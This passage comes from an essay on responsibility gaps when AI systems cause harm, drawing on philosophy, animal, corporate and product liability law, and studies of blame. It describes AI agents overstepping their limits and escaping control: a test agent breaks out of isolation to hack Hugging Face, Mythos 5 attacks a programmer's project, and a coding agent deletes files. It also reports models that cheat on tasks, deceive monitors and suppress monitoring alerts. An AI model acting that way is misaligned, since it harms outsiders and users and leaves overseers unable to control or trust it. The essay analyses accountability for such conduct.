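Moving the risk onto a minority saves more lives than halving it, but it exposes a million people to five times their original risk for everyone else's benefit. Protecting half the population completely is unequal too, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could distribute risk in this second way, with one country's soldiers out of danger and the other country's civilians somewhat safer.

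The coding agent's customers choose to use it and benefit from it, but an outsider, like the programmer whose project Mythos 5 attacked, gets nothing in return for the risk. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, a developer cannot justify that risk by pointing to the hours its customers save. The developer would have to show that outsiders are safer than they would be if human programmers did the same work.

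Simpson and Müller suspect that the kind of responsibility gap they describe arises only for systems that cannot choose their own ends. A coding agent that disregards users is an awkward case, because its developers did not instill that disregard on purpose and the agent did not choose it.

### The view that there was never a gap

Some philosophers think the people behind a machine usually have enough control and knowledge to be responsible for what it does. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. A commander who can keep a weapon on the ground has some control over whether it bombs anyone, even if the weapon makes a decision after launch. Likewise, a developer can withhold a coding agent or remove its ability to delete.

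*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar conclusion and treats the user as the most obvious culprit, because people who knowingly take a risk accept responsibility for it.

This principle makes too many people responsible, at least if responsibility means being open to blame. Every driver knows that driving can kill, but most of us would not blame a careful, sober driver who can't stop in time when a child runs out from behind a van. The driver with epilepsy is different because she took an unreasonable risk. Foreseeing a harm is therefore not enough for blame, and we still have to ask how much risk was acceptable.

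The focus on users also fits coding agents poorly. The developer has seen the test results, while the customer may have seen only an advertisement. The chapter describes a soldier who kills the wrong person because a defective drone gave him false information, and suggests that most people would consider him less responsible than if he had used a pistol. A customer who relied on the developer's assurances has a similar excuse, but a deployer who knew about the three deletions does not.

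In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard argues that some of our ways of holding others responsible remain available when machines cause harm. For example, we can demand explanations from people and impose sanctions on a machine to correct its behavior. But correcting the coding agent may be mere quality control, which does not settle whom the customer can fairly blame.

Peter Königs is more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), where he complains that people who believe in gaps have not said clearly enough when gaps occur or why they would be so bad. This is a reasonable complaint about Matthias, who treats every error that nobody could predict individually as part of the gap. Most of the coding agent's deletions would not belong in the gap, because the developer could foresee them as a group and could easily have prevented many of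 them.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the two sides often talk past each other because they disagree about an older question, which is what makes people responsible. Before Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, philosophers commonly assumed that certain facts about people, such as their ability to do otherwise, make them responsible, and that we should hold them responsible only if those facts are true of them. Strawson reversed this order, arguing that our practice of responding to one another with resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes makes people responsible.

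Sparrow's argument fits the older view. He asks who has the required autonomy and control, and concludes that nobody does. Himmelreich also discusses control but concludes that a commander has it. Others start from our responsibility practices and see no reason these can't extend to new technology. Oimann and Tollon found no one who takes this approach and still believes in a gap.

That combination makes more sense than its lack of supporters suggests. Even if our practices determine who is responsible, the attitudes involved have to be fitting. Otherwise young children would become responsible as soon as most people blamed them. Suppose a coding agent with a very low error rate deletes the only copy of a student's thesis to free up disk space. She is furious because the agent treated her thesis as worthless, and she wouldn't be if lightning had struck her computer. But resentment does not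 fit the developer, who took every reasonable precaution, or the agent, which can't understand what she holds against it. She has a complaint and nobody to direct it to, so there is a responsibility gap whichever way we answer the older question.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

In such a case, somebody could volunteer to take the blame, as Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose for autonomous weapons in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. They agree with Sparrow that neither the programmers nor the machine can properly take the blame. But before an army deploys such weapons, a president or general could accept what they call "blank check" responsibility for whatever the weapons do. This responsibility would come with holding a prestigious office, and the office-holder would receive praise as well as blame.

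Champagne and Tonkens admit that this is close to scapegoating. They think the officer's free and informed consent makes it fair, and they compare the officer to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the crew's actions as part of the job. If nobody is willing to sign, the army should not use the weapons.

Some philosophers object that nobody can become blameworthy by agreeing to it. Blaming someone implies that they did something wrong. A general who took every reasonable precaution did nothing wrong, and signing doesn't change that, just as you don't come to deserve hatred by announcing that people may hate you. If the general was careless, the carelessness justifies blame with or without a signature. At most, the signature could make the general legally liable.

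A more modest proposal is that people can take on answerability, much as they take on an obligation by making a promise. Even after the deletion, an engineer who worked on the coding agent could commit to explaining to the customer what happened, apologizing to her, and trying to prevent it from happening again. Unlike an insurance payment, this would give her a particular person who owes her an explanation, which she could insist on or let go. A stranger could not do this, since a stranger has nothing to explain. The obvious weakness is that nobody may volunteer, so companies might have to make answering to customers part of someone's job.

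The objection to the blank check seems right about blame, but a signature can still be useful before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens expect that officers who will have to answer for a weapon will work hard to make sure it behaves. Suppose a company requires a named executive to approve the coding agent's release, with the test results attached. If the executive approves a rate of about 3,000 deletions per million runs, others can examine that decision. Signing without reading the results would be careless. Without this rule, everyone at the company might assume that somebody else had checked the results.

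### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

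OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company takes the problem seriously and, since the break-in, has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for detecting when agents depart from its instructions or goals. This was a press statement, not a legal defense, and the court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

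The suit accuses OpenAI of creating the risk, failing to reduce it and causing the particular harm. Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also says that this lack of safeguards led to the break-in (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general has joined a coalition that makes a similar complaint about careless testing (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

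Bonta writes that the models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks", try to deceive the systems that monitor them, and attack outsiders. This sounds like a description of bad character, but he offers it as evidence against OpenAI. This is the relocation objection in practice, since the worse the models' dispositions are, the more the company has to explain.

Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". He probably means that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not which company the agent would attack or when. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, isolating the agent counts against OpenAI, because there is little reason to do so unless you think it might do damage outside. But isolation was also a precaution, so the dispute should be more about whether OpenAI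 did enough to contain the danger than about whether it foresaw it.

OpenAI's remark about other labs does little to show that it couldn't have foreseen the problem. If every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI almost certainly knew about it. The remark might better support a claim that OpenAI took reasonable precautions, if it shows that even careful developers don't yet know how to prevent such incidents. But a whole industry can be careless, and if nobody knows how to contain such agents, that may be a reason to test them less freely.

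Some of Bonta's evidence also comes too late to show what OpenAI knew in July. He cites the company's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and research it published in November showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These may support his claim that the danger continues and his demand that OpenAI change its practices. But to show that the July break-in was foreseeable, he needs evidence of what the company knew, or should have known, before it ran the test.

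### Harms that nobody could have known about

Some tendencies are too rare to find with any reasonable amount of testing. If an agent deletes files once in a million runs, the developer needs about 3 million test runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once. If customers then run the agent 100 million times, it will delete files in about 100 of those runs. The developer could look for unusual circumstances that make deletions more likely, but it can't anticipate all of them.

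In these cases the developer has a good excuse, though it may not last long. Perhaps nobody could have been expected to test for the mishandled folders that apparently led an agent to delete 48,000 files, but any developer of coding agents can test for them now. Many gaps of this kind will therefore close after the first few accidents, though not for the people harmed in them.

Harm can also result from several decisions that were each reasonable. Suppose a developer tests its agent on computers that keep deleted files for 30 days, so deletions do no lasting harm. A deployer runs the agent on cheaper machines that erase files immediately. Another company sells an extension that lets the agent free up disk space without asking. Each company may have had good reasons and not known what the others were doing, yet together they have caused thousands of permanent losses. At Zeebrugge, by contrast,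 several people had plainly been careless. Often the deployer could have tested the complete system and is to blame for not doing so. But if customers install the extension themselves, perhaps no company ever sees the complete system.

The last difficulty is that people can change a model after its release. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download and train further. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's own retraining service to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with only 10 harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on harmless data also weakened the model's safety training, though less.

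If someone deliberately makes a model malicious, that person is to blame for the harm it does. The developer may have to answer for publishing the weights if it knew how easily people could misuse them. Accidental changes are harder to judge. Suppose a small firm trains a downloaded model on old customer letters so that it writes in the firm's style, and the training also makes the model more likely to delete files. The developer's test results no longer apply to the model, and the developer can't recall the firm's copy. The firm ought to retest the model, but it may not know that training for style can affect other behavior, and it may not be able to afford a thousand test runs.

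## How the law treats dangerous tendencies in animals, companies and products

Biting dogs raise much the same problem as the coding agent. An owner may know that a dog tends to bite without knowing whom it will bite or when, and no one can hold the dog itself to account. English judges long ago made the keeper liable for the harm that the dog's tendency causes.

The common law treated wild and tame species differently. Anyone who kept a bear was liable for the harm it did, even if that bear had always been gentle. The keeper of a dog was liable only if he knew that his dog was vicious. People call this the "one free bite" rule, though a dog can show that it is dangerous without biting anyone. In both cases liability was strict, meaning victims did not have to prove the keeper careless.

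The *Animals Act 1971* replaced these rules in England and Wales with similar ones. A keeper is liable for any damage caused by an animal of a dangerous species, roughly one that people in the British Isles don't commonly domesticate and whose adults are likely to do severe damage. Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* explains that the keeper is liable even if they took every precaution or didn't know of the danger. For other animals, section 2(2) makes the keeper liable if three conditions are met.

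1. The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless somebody restrained it, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
2. The reason for this was a characteristic that animals of its species do not normally have, or normally have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew about the characteristic.

The condition about unusual characteristics has been hard to interpret. In one case, horses panicked and escaped from their field, and one hit a car and injured the driver. The trial judge found that the keepers were not negligent, as Lady Justice Hale noted in the Court of Appeal. Panic is normal in a frightened horse, so whether the condition is met depends on how it is read. *Bodey v Hall* describes two readings. The narrow reading covers only a normally docile animal that acts out of character. The wide reading also covers an animal that does what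 its species typically does in the circumstances.

In *Mirvahedy v Henley and another* (2003), the House of Lords chose the wide reading by three votes to two and held the keepers liable. Lord Nicholls explained that a permanent feature of a species may still not count. For example, a cow's weight can cause serious injury, but all cows are heavy all the time. According to the law firm Thompsons' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act*, the Court of Appeal later held that a keeper need not know that his own horse has bolted before, as long as he knows that horses tend to bolt in such circumstances.

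Suppose courts applied these conditions to the coding agent. Deleting files in 3 of 1,000 runs may not make a deletion likely, but the damage from a deletion is likely to be severe. If the agent deletes files mainly when the disk is full, the tendency resembles the horse's panic. Because the developer knows about the tendency, it would then be liable if it counted as the keeper, however careful it had been, and the court would not have to decide how many deletions are acceptable. But if all coding agents deleted files at the same low rate in all circumstances, the tendency would be more like the cow's weight.

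People who live with a dog learn its habits, so the keeper is usually the person who knows about the danger. This may not be true of a model. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights but not its test results, a firm that downloads the weights keeps the model without knowing of the danger. The developer knows of the danger but isn't the keeper of the firm's copy, so neither would be liable under section 2(2). But a dog's first bite is evidence about only that dog, whereas all copies of a model have the same weights. Once the public hears of one deletion, no keeper of that model can easily claim ignorance.

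The UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considers another strict rule, from the nineteenth-century case of Rylands v Fletcher, in which a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. Under this rule, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land can be liable if it escapes. The post discusses whether the owner of an escaped AI agent, to be liable, must have foreseen only the kind of harm it caused or also how it caused it. The same question arises for Matthias's galloping robot pet. But English courts apply the Rylands rule only to harm to land, so they would have to extend it to cover deleted files.

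### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Josh Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard have proposed sorting AI agents the way medieval English law sorted dogs and their wild relatives. The scheme, which Weinstock describes in *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (Harvard Gazette, 2026), rates agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are. Domestication covers whether somebody is responsible for an agent and whether anyone can control it. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) gives further examples.

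| Class | Danger | Responsible owner? | Example | Who answers for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong legal advice | The owner |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | The owner, under closer regulation |
| Fox | Low | No | An open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified | Usually nobody, unless its creator was malicious or extremely careless |
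| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties people's crypto wallets and has no clear owner | Perhaps nobody |

Medieval people tolerated foxes and killed wolves. Farrar points out that these categories were practical, not moral judgments of the animals. The law could also require owners to make their dogs less dangerous. Under the Charter of the Forest of 1217, people who lived in the royal forests had to have three claws cut from each dog's forefoot so that it couldn't chase the king's deer. Owners who didn't do this paid three shillings. Taking away a coding agent's ability to delete files also limits the harm it can do, but in a kinder way.

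Weinstock wants to bring the AI agents likened to foxes and wolves under human rules. A bank's website could block any agent that doesn't carry something like a dog collar identifying its owner. The law might treat an agent with no owner as something like a corporation, so that people could sue it.

One weakness of the scheme is that an AI can have an owner and still be out of control. Farrar describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. They were out of control, but California easily worked out whom to sue. The Animals Act deals with runaways better. Under section 6, if nobody owns or possesses an animal any longer, its last keeper remains its keeper until somebody else takes it over. A similar rule for AI would give many wolves an owner again, including agents that someone set running and forgot. It would not help if agents had created other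 agents through so many layers that nobody could trace them back to a person, the case that worries Weinstock most.

### Companies with a bad culture

The law makes keepers pay for an animal's bad character, but it can punish a company itself for its character. Many crimes require intention, knowledge or recklessness. A company has no mind in the ordinary sense, so courts have often looked for a senior manager with a guilty mind. This makes large companies hard to convict, because their senior managers may know little about what happens lower down.

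Section 12.3 of Australia's federal Criminal Code also lets prosecutors prove that a company authorized or permitted a crime by showing that it had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that it failed to create a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture means an attitude, policy, rule or practice in the company or the relevant part of it. One relevant factor is whether the employee who committed the crime reasonably believed that a senior manager would have approved.

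Suppose a trucking company never tells its drivers to falsify their records, but drivers who record their real hours lose their bonuses, and no manager asks how anyone could have finished a trip so fast. A court might convict the company even if no single manager intended the false records. Australian prosecutors have rarely relied on the corporate culture provision, though, so it is hard to say how well it works.

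The law professor Pamela Bucy made a similar proposal in *Corporate Ethos* (1991). Under US federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company forbade it. Bucy objected that this rule treats careful and lawless companies alike. She wanted prosecutors to have to prove that the company's ethos encouraged the crime. They could look at the company's goals, how it trains and monitors employees, how it responded to earlier offenses, and what it pays people for. An ethos can outlast everyone who works at the company, so it is not just the sum of the employees' characters.

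Bucy's proposal works like the character theory of excuses, because it excuses a company when an employee does something out of character for the company. Moore's objection about the honest accountant who steals once is weaker for companies, because a court that excuses the company can still punish the employee.

Punishing a company makes sense because it has assets to pay a fine and officers who can answer for it and change how it runs. The officers can hear the complaint in court and explain what happened. They can then dismiss managers and change the bonus scheme under the court's supervision. A model has no money or officers, and it can't decide to retrain itself. Giving it its own fund, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, would supply only the assets.

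Punishing companies also challenges Sparrow's claim that nobody can punish a thing that can't suffer, since a company feels nothing when it pays a fine. Sparrow could reply that its shareholders and employees feel it. But many of them had nothing to do with the crime, so a punishment meant to make them suffer would fall largely on the wrong people. More plausibly, a company can deserve condemnation because, through the people who run it, it can understand a complaint and reform.

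If a developer's staff saw the agent delete files and said nothing because the corporate culture rewarded only fast releases, that would count against the company's character as well as the model's. But section 12.3 covers only the guilty state of mind. Someone must also have carried out the criminal act, and under the Code that is normally an employee, officer or agent of the company. The UK Human Rights Blog raises the question of whether an AI agent is legally its owner's agent. It probably isn't, since legal agents are normally persons.

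### Products that behave unexpectedly

Product liability does not require a guilty mind. In many American states, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design. The maker could have designed the coding agent to ask before deleting anything, which would have taken customers far less time than it could have saved them. That is good evidence of a defective design, whether the deletions express disregard for users or are only noise.

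The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Council of the EU, 2024) uses a different test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the European Parliament's summary, the rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The rules address several arguments that a developer might make.

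| Developer's argument | Rule in the directive |
| --- | --- |
| Software isn't a product. | Software is a product, even if customers only use it online, and AI developers count as manufacturers. |
| The system learned this behavior after we sold it. | A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm. |
| The defect appeared after release. | This is no defense if the defect came from software or updates under the maker's control. |
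| Nobody can show how the model caused the loss. | If the complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the maker can try to rebut it. |
| We warned our customers. | A warning alone can't make a defective product safe. |
| Our contract excludes liability. | The contract doesn't bind the victim on this point. |

The rule about unexpected behavior applies directly to Matthias's learning machines. If the galloping robot pet injured a child, its maker could not avoid liability by showing that the pet had learned to gallop in the family's apartment. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the executive in the elevator would get no compensation under it.

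A court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This rule suits AI models well, since copies of a model are more alike than any two cars from the same factory.

The directive covers deleted files for the first time, but only if their owner is a private person who does not use them for work. The student who lost her thesis might have a claim, unless she could restore it from a backup for free. Most of the coding agent's customers probably would not have a claim, because they are professional programmers.

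A developer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Its own ignorance of the defect is not enough. It is unclear how a court would treat an agent that deletes files once in a million runs, since such a tendency could be discovered in principle but not in practice.

### What defendants in California may not argue

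In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) uses the case to explain a bill that rules out such arguments, although the committee found no defendant who had won with one.

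The bill became California *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense in a civil suit, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still use every other defense and can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether someone else was partly at fault.

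The final law does not create strict liability, because victims must still prove their whole case. TechNet, an industry group, had complained that an earlier version would. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the example of a company that skips safety tests to save money and releases navigation software for self-driving cars. At an unmarked road closure, the software makes a car speed up and hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty by testing too little, and that the breach caused her injuries. The company could still blame the car's manufacturer for not fitting a manual override.

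The law bars Sparrow's argument that a defendant isn't responsible because the machine made its own decision, but it leaves room for Matthias's argument that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. The Assembly's analysis is misleading because it describes the second argument as one the bill is meant to rule out, when the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Test results like the coding agent's three deletions make that defense much harder to sustain in California.

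A German court went further in June 2026 by treating an AI's output as the company's own. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which it called "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Defenders of character-based accounts also see an output as an expression, but of the model's character rather than the company's business.

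### Gaps for the companies that train models

Some lawyers think existing law can deal with harm from AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, concluded in July 2026 that English law needs no special regime for it, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "technological exceptionalism" for the assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary liability rules. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Stanford paper arguing that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap.

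Others still find gaps, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, thinks they are especially serious for model developers. One difficulty is the standard of care: Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that lawyers have struggled to sue software companies for negligence because it is hard to say what a careful developer would have done. This is Simpson and Müller's problem of the tolerance level. American software companies also make customers sign contracts that disclaim liability, though these would not normally bind an outsider like the programmer whose project Mythos 5 attacked.

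Developers can also blame the others involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customized the agent and the user who gave it the task. The EU directive partly solves this by letting a victim claim the whole sum from any liable manufacturer. But a component's maker is not liable if the larger product's design caused the defect. A developer could therefore argue that its model was only a component and that the deployer should have added a confirmation question. Srinivasan (2026) thinks the usual chain of developer, deployer and user breaks down further when many agents work together, and wants lawmakers to require records that make the agents' actions traceable.

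The directive also leaves a gap for harm during testing, because a company isn't liable for a product that it hasn't yet put on the market or into service. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation, and Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive anyway because it is a company. A separate proposal, the EU's AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for negligence, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such rules, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among European lawmakers over bringing them back. One Green member argued that people never call a phone charger innovative when it explodes in someone's house.

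Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents*, also thinks current law falls short. There are practical reasons to make developers pay even if they are not to blame. Lawfare argues that developers choose the training data and safeguards, so they are usually best placed to reduce the risk, and that they can spread the cost through their prices.

### Why a trial may not rely on bad character

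The rules about animals and companies let courts use bad character against somebody. But US Federal Rule of Evidence 404 generally forbids courts to use a person's character as proof of what the person did. In a burglary trial, for example, the prosecutor can't tell the jury about the defendant's earlier burglaries to argue that he tends to burgle houses and therefore probably burgled this one.

In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that character is relevant, but courts exclude evidence of it because jurors are likely to give it too much weight. Jurors may also convict a man because they dislike him or because he got away with something earlier. He would also have to defend his whole life when he had prepared to answer one charge.

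The rule has exceptions. A prosecutor may use earlier acts to prove something other than character, such as motive, knowledge or that the act was not an accident. A defendant may present evidence of his own good character, which the prosecutor may then rebut. Rule 406 also allows evidence of habit, such as a driver's routine of stopping at a particular crossing, because a specific, regular habit is better evidence of what someone did on one occasion than a general trait like carelessness.

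Rule 404 shows that judging someone by their character can be unfair even when the judgment is accurate. It doesn't refute Hume, because he infers a person's character from an act and the rule blocks the opposite inference, from character to act.

Most of these reasons don't apply to a model. Suppose a customer's files vanish while the coding agent is running, the logs are missing, and the developer suggests that she deleted the files herself. If the agent deletes files in 30 of 10,000 runs and customers do so by mistake in 1 of 10,000, and there is no other explanation, the odds are about 30 to 1 that the agent did it. A model isn't a person under the rule and has no reputation to defend, so it would be strange to exclude the test results for its sake. The developer, which is on trial, gets more protection. The customer generally can't argue that the developer was careless this time because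 it was careless with other products, but she can use the test results to prove that it knew about this danger.

### Compensation and blame

The keepers of the panicking horses had to pay although they had taken reasonable care. Under section 10 of the Animals Act, a court treats such damage as the keeper's fault for certain purposes, such as reducing the compensation of a victim who was careless. Parliament would not have needed this provision if keepers were always at fault. Strict liability compensates victims even when nobody may be to blame, so it does not close the moral gap.

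If a court finds that a developer was negligent, this is good evidence that the developer was also morally at fault. In that case there was no responsibility gap, because the developer was already to blame before the lawsuit.

The law can do more for answerability. Under the EU directive, a victim with a plausible claim can ask a court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. She might learn that the developer saw three deletions in its tests and decided that a confirmation question would annoy people. She would then know what happened and which decision to object to, though nobody has to apologize to her.

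A criminal conviction for corporate culture comes closest to a moral judgment, since the court condemns the company for what it is like. But the court does not judge the model, and such a conviction does not help when the company behaved well.

How much this matters depends on what the victim lost. Moffatt wanted money that Air Canada's chatbot had promised him, and once the airline paid, he may not have needed to blame anyone. Sparrow was thinking of people whose relatives had died. If an army paid them but insisted it had done nothing wrong, they still would not know who was responsible.

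## Whom people blame when an AI system causes harm

Hume based his theory on how people blame one another, so experiments can test part of it. The evidence on human wrongdoers partly supports him. *Lucky or clever?* (Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) proposes a model in which people judge someone's responsibility by what an action reveals about them and by the causal role it played. Hume can explain why people care what an action reveals, but less easily why its causal role matters too. For example, people blame a reckless stone-thrower more if the stone hits someone.

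According to earlier research summarized in Park's *Not That Important Why You Did It*, people who attribute a crime to the offender's traits tend to blame the offender more and to prefer punishment to rehabilitation. Attributing it to poverty or peer pressure tends to have the opposite effect.

If people judge AI systems in the same way, tracing a deletion to the coding agent's disregard for users should make them blame the agent more. It might also make them blame the developer less, which would matter more in practice because the developer can pay compensation, explain itself and retrain the agent.

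### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher predicted that people harmed by robots will want somebody punished but will often find nobody who deserves it.

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people want to punish that agent or whoever is responsible for it.
2. As robots do more of our work, they will cause more of the harm.
3. People will therefore want to punish robots or their makers.
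4. Often neither will deserve it.
5. The desire to punish will then have no fitting target.

This retribution gap differs from the responsibility gap. Danaher thinks people deserve this kind of punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. Suppose the coding agent's developer was merely careless when it left out the confirmation question. The developer is to blame, so there is no responsibility gap, but a customer who wants to see someone punished will still be disappointed. Large teams make this worse, because each engineer may deserve far too little blame to match the harm.

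A believer in retribution could reply that if nobody deserves punishment, nothing is missing, since no guilty person has escaped. Danaher accepts this, but he worries that disappointed people may lose trust in the courts or turn on makers who took every reasonable precaution.

They may also punish the robot, much as Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*. Danaher cites studies in which people blamed robots more when the robots looked human and less when the robots explained what they were doing. A company that wanted people to blame its robots would therefore have a reason to build robots that look human and don't explain their actions.

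### Blaming a robot, a chatbot and a pilot

People were willing to blame machines long before today's chatbots. In a 2012 study by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with a robot named Robovie. At the end, Robovie miscounted the items the student had found in a scavenger hunt and refused them a $20 prize. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* reports that most of the students argued with Robovie and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65 percent held it at least somewhat morally accountable, though less than they would a human. Arguing with the robot looks like what Kauppinen calls reactive blame, since the students were demanding a response.

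People seem much less willing to blame chatbots when researchers ask about them in general. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) asked 162 people how much chatbots control, and are responsible for, what they do. The average answer was 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 7. To explain their answers, 39 percent wrote that a chatbot is just code, 31 percent pointed to the humans behind it, and 30 percent wrote that it is a machine without consciousness. So most people who denied that chatbots are responsible did not name a human who is.

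The same participants chose between apologies for a chatbot's mistakes. They generally preferred one that explained the mistake to a bare "I'm sorry" or an expression of sympathy, although sympathy did better when the chatbot had given a woman stereotyped career advice. This might mean that people want a chatbot to answer for its mistakes even if they don't hold it accountable. But the participants may just have found the explanation useful, as they would an error message.

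In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven examples of manipulative chatbot replies, such as exaggerated agreement or prying into private matters. Participants held the company, the model or the user responsible, and often described responsibility as shared or unclear.

People blame an AI much more when a story shows it choosing to do something wrong. In a story used in Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, an AI system hacks into bank accounts. About 160 people read one of three versions and rated the AI and its user separately, from 0 to 100.

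| What the AI decided for itself | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, because the user told it to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| To hack the accounts, after the user asked it to make money | 74 | 50 |
| To seek power, and to hack the accounts as a means | 73 | 49 |

The user gets much less blame in the second version than in the first, but the user also behaves much better in the second, so the AI's greater independence can't fully explain the drop. In the third version the AI is even more independent, yet the ratings hardly change. Another experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack the accounts. The human received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same decision.

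Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's example on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the example, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. On average, participants rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, although Sparrow had expected people to be reluctant to hold a machine morally responsible. In Japan, the difference from the midpoint could have been due to chance. The human pilot received considerably more blame than the AI pilot (d = 0.89, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and 0.8 usually counts as large).

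It is unclear how well this fits Hume's view. The people who read about the hacking blamed the AI even though they learned of only one crime and nothing about its lasting traits. They may have inferred a bad character from the crime, as Hume would expect, or they may have blamed the AI for the crime alone.

The results also can't show that an AI deserves the blame it gets. Kneer and Christen consider it uncontroversial that autonomous systems can't be morally responsible, so they conclude that people are misplacing blame. Altehenger and colleagues, who think an AI taxi can be blameworthy for its indifference, could say that people are partly right. Kraaijeveld (2019) argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that our retributive intuitions don't justify punishing anyone for harm by robots when there is no clear candidate for blame. He thinks we should take responsibility for these intuitions,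 much as we might for an unconscious bias. If he is right, a theory like Hume's, which starts from our feelings of blame, needs a way to correct those feelings.

### Whether giving the AI a mind protects the company

In 2020, only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians at Stanford Medical Center were among the first to get COVID-19 vaccines, while some administrators and remote workers were included. The center's leaders apologized and blamed "very complex algorithms", and some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could similarly evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

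In the first study in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people read stories based on real incidents and divided the responsibility among the parties. On average, they assigned the AI only 8 percent. People who saw more of a mind in the AI assigned more responsibility to it and less to the company, but this was only a correlation.

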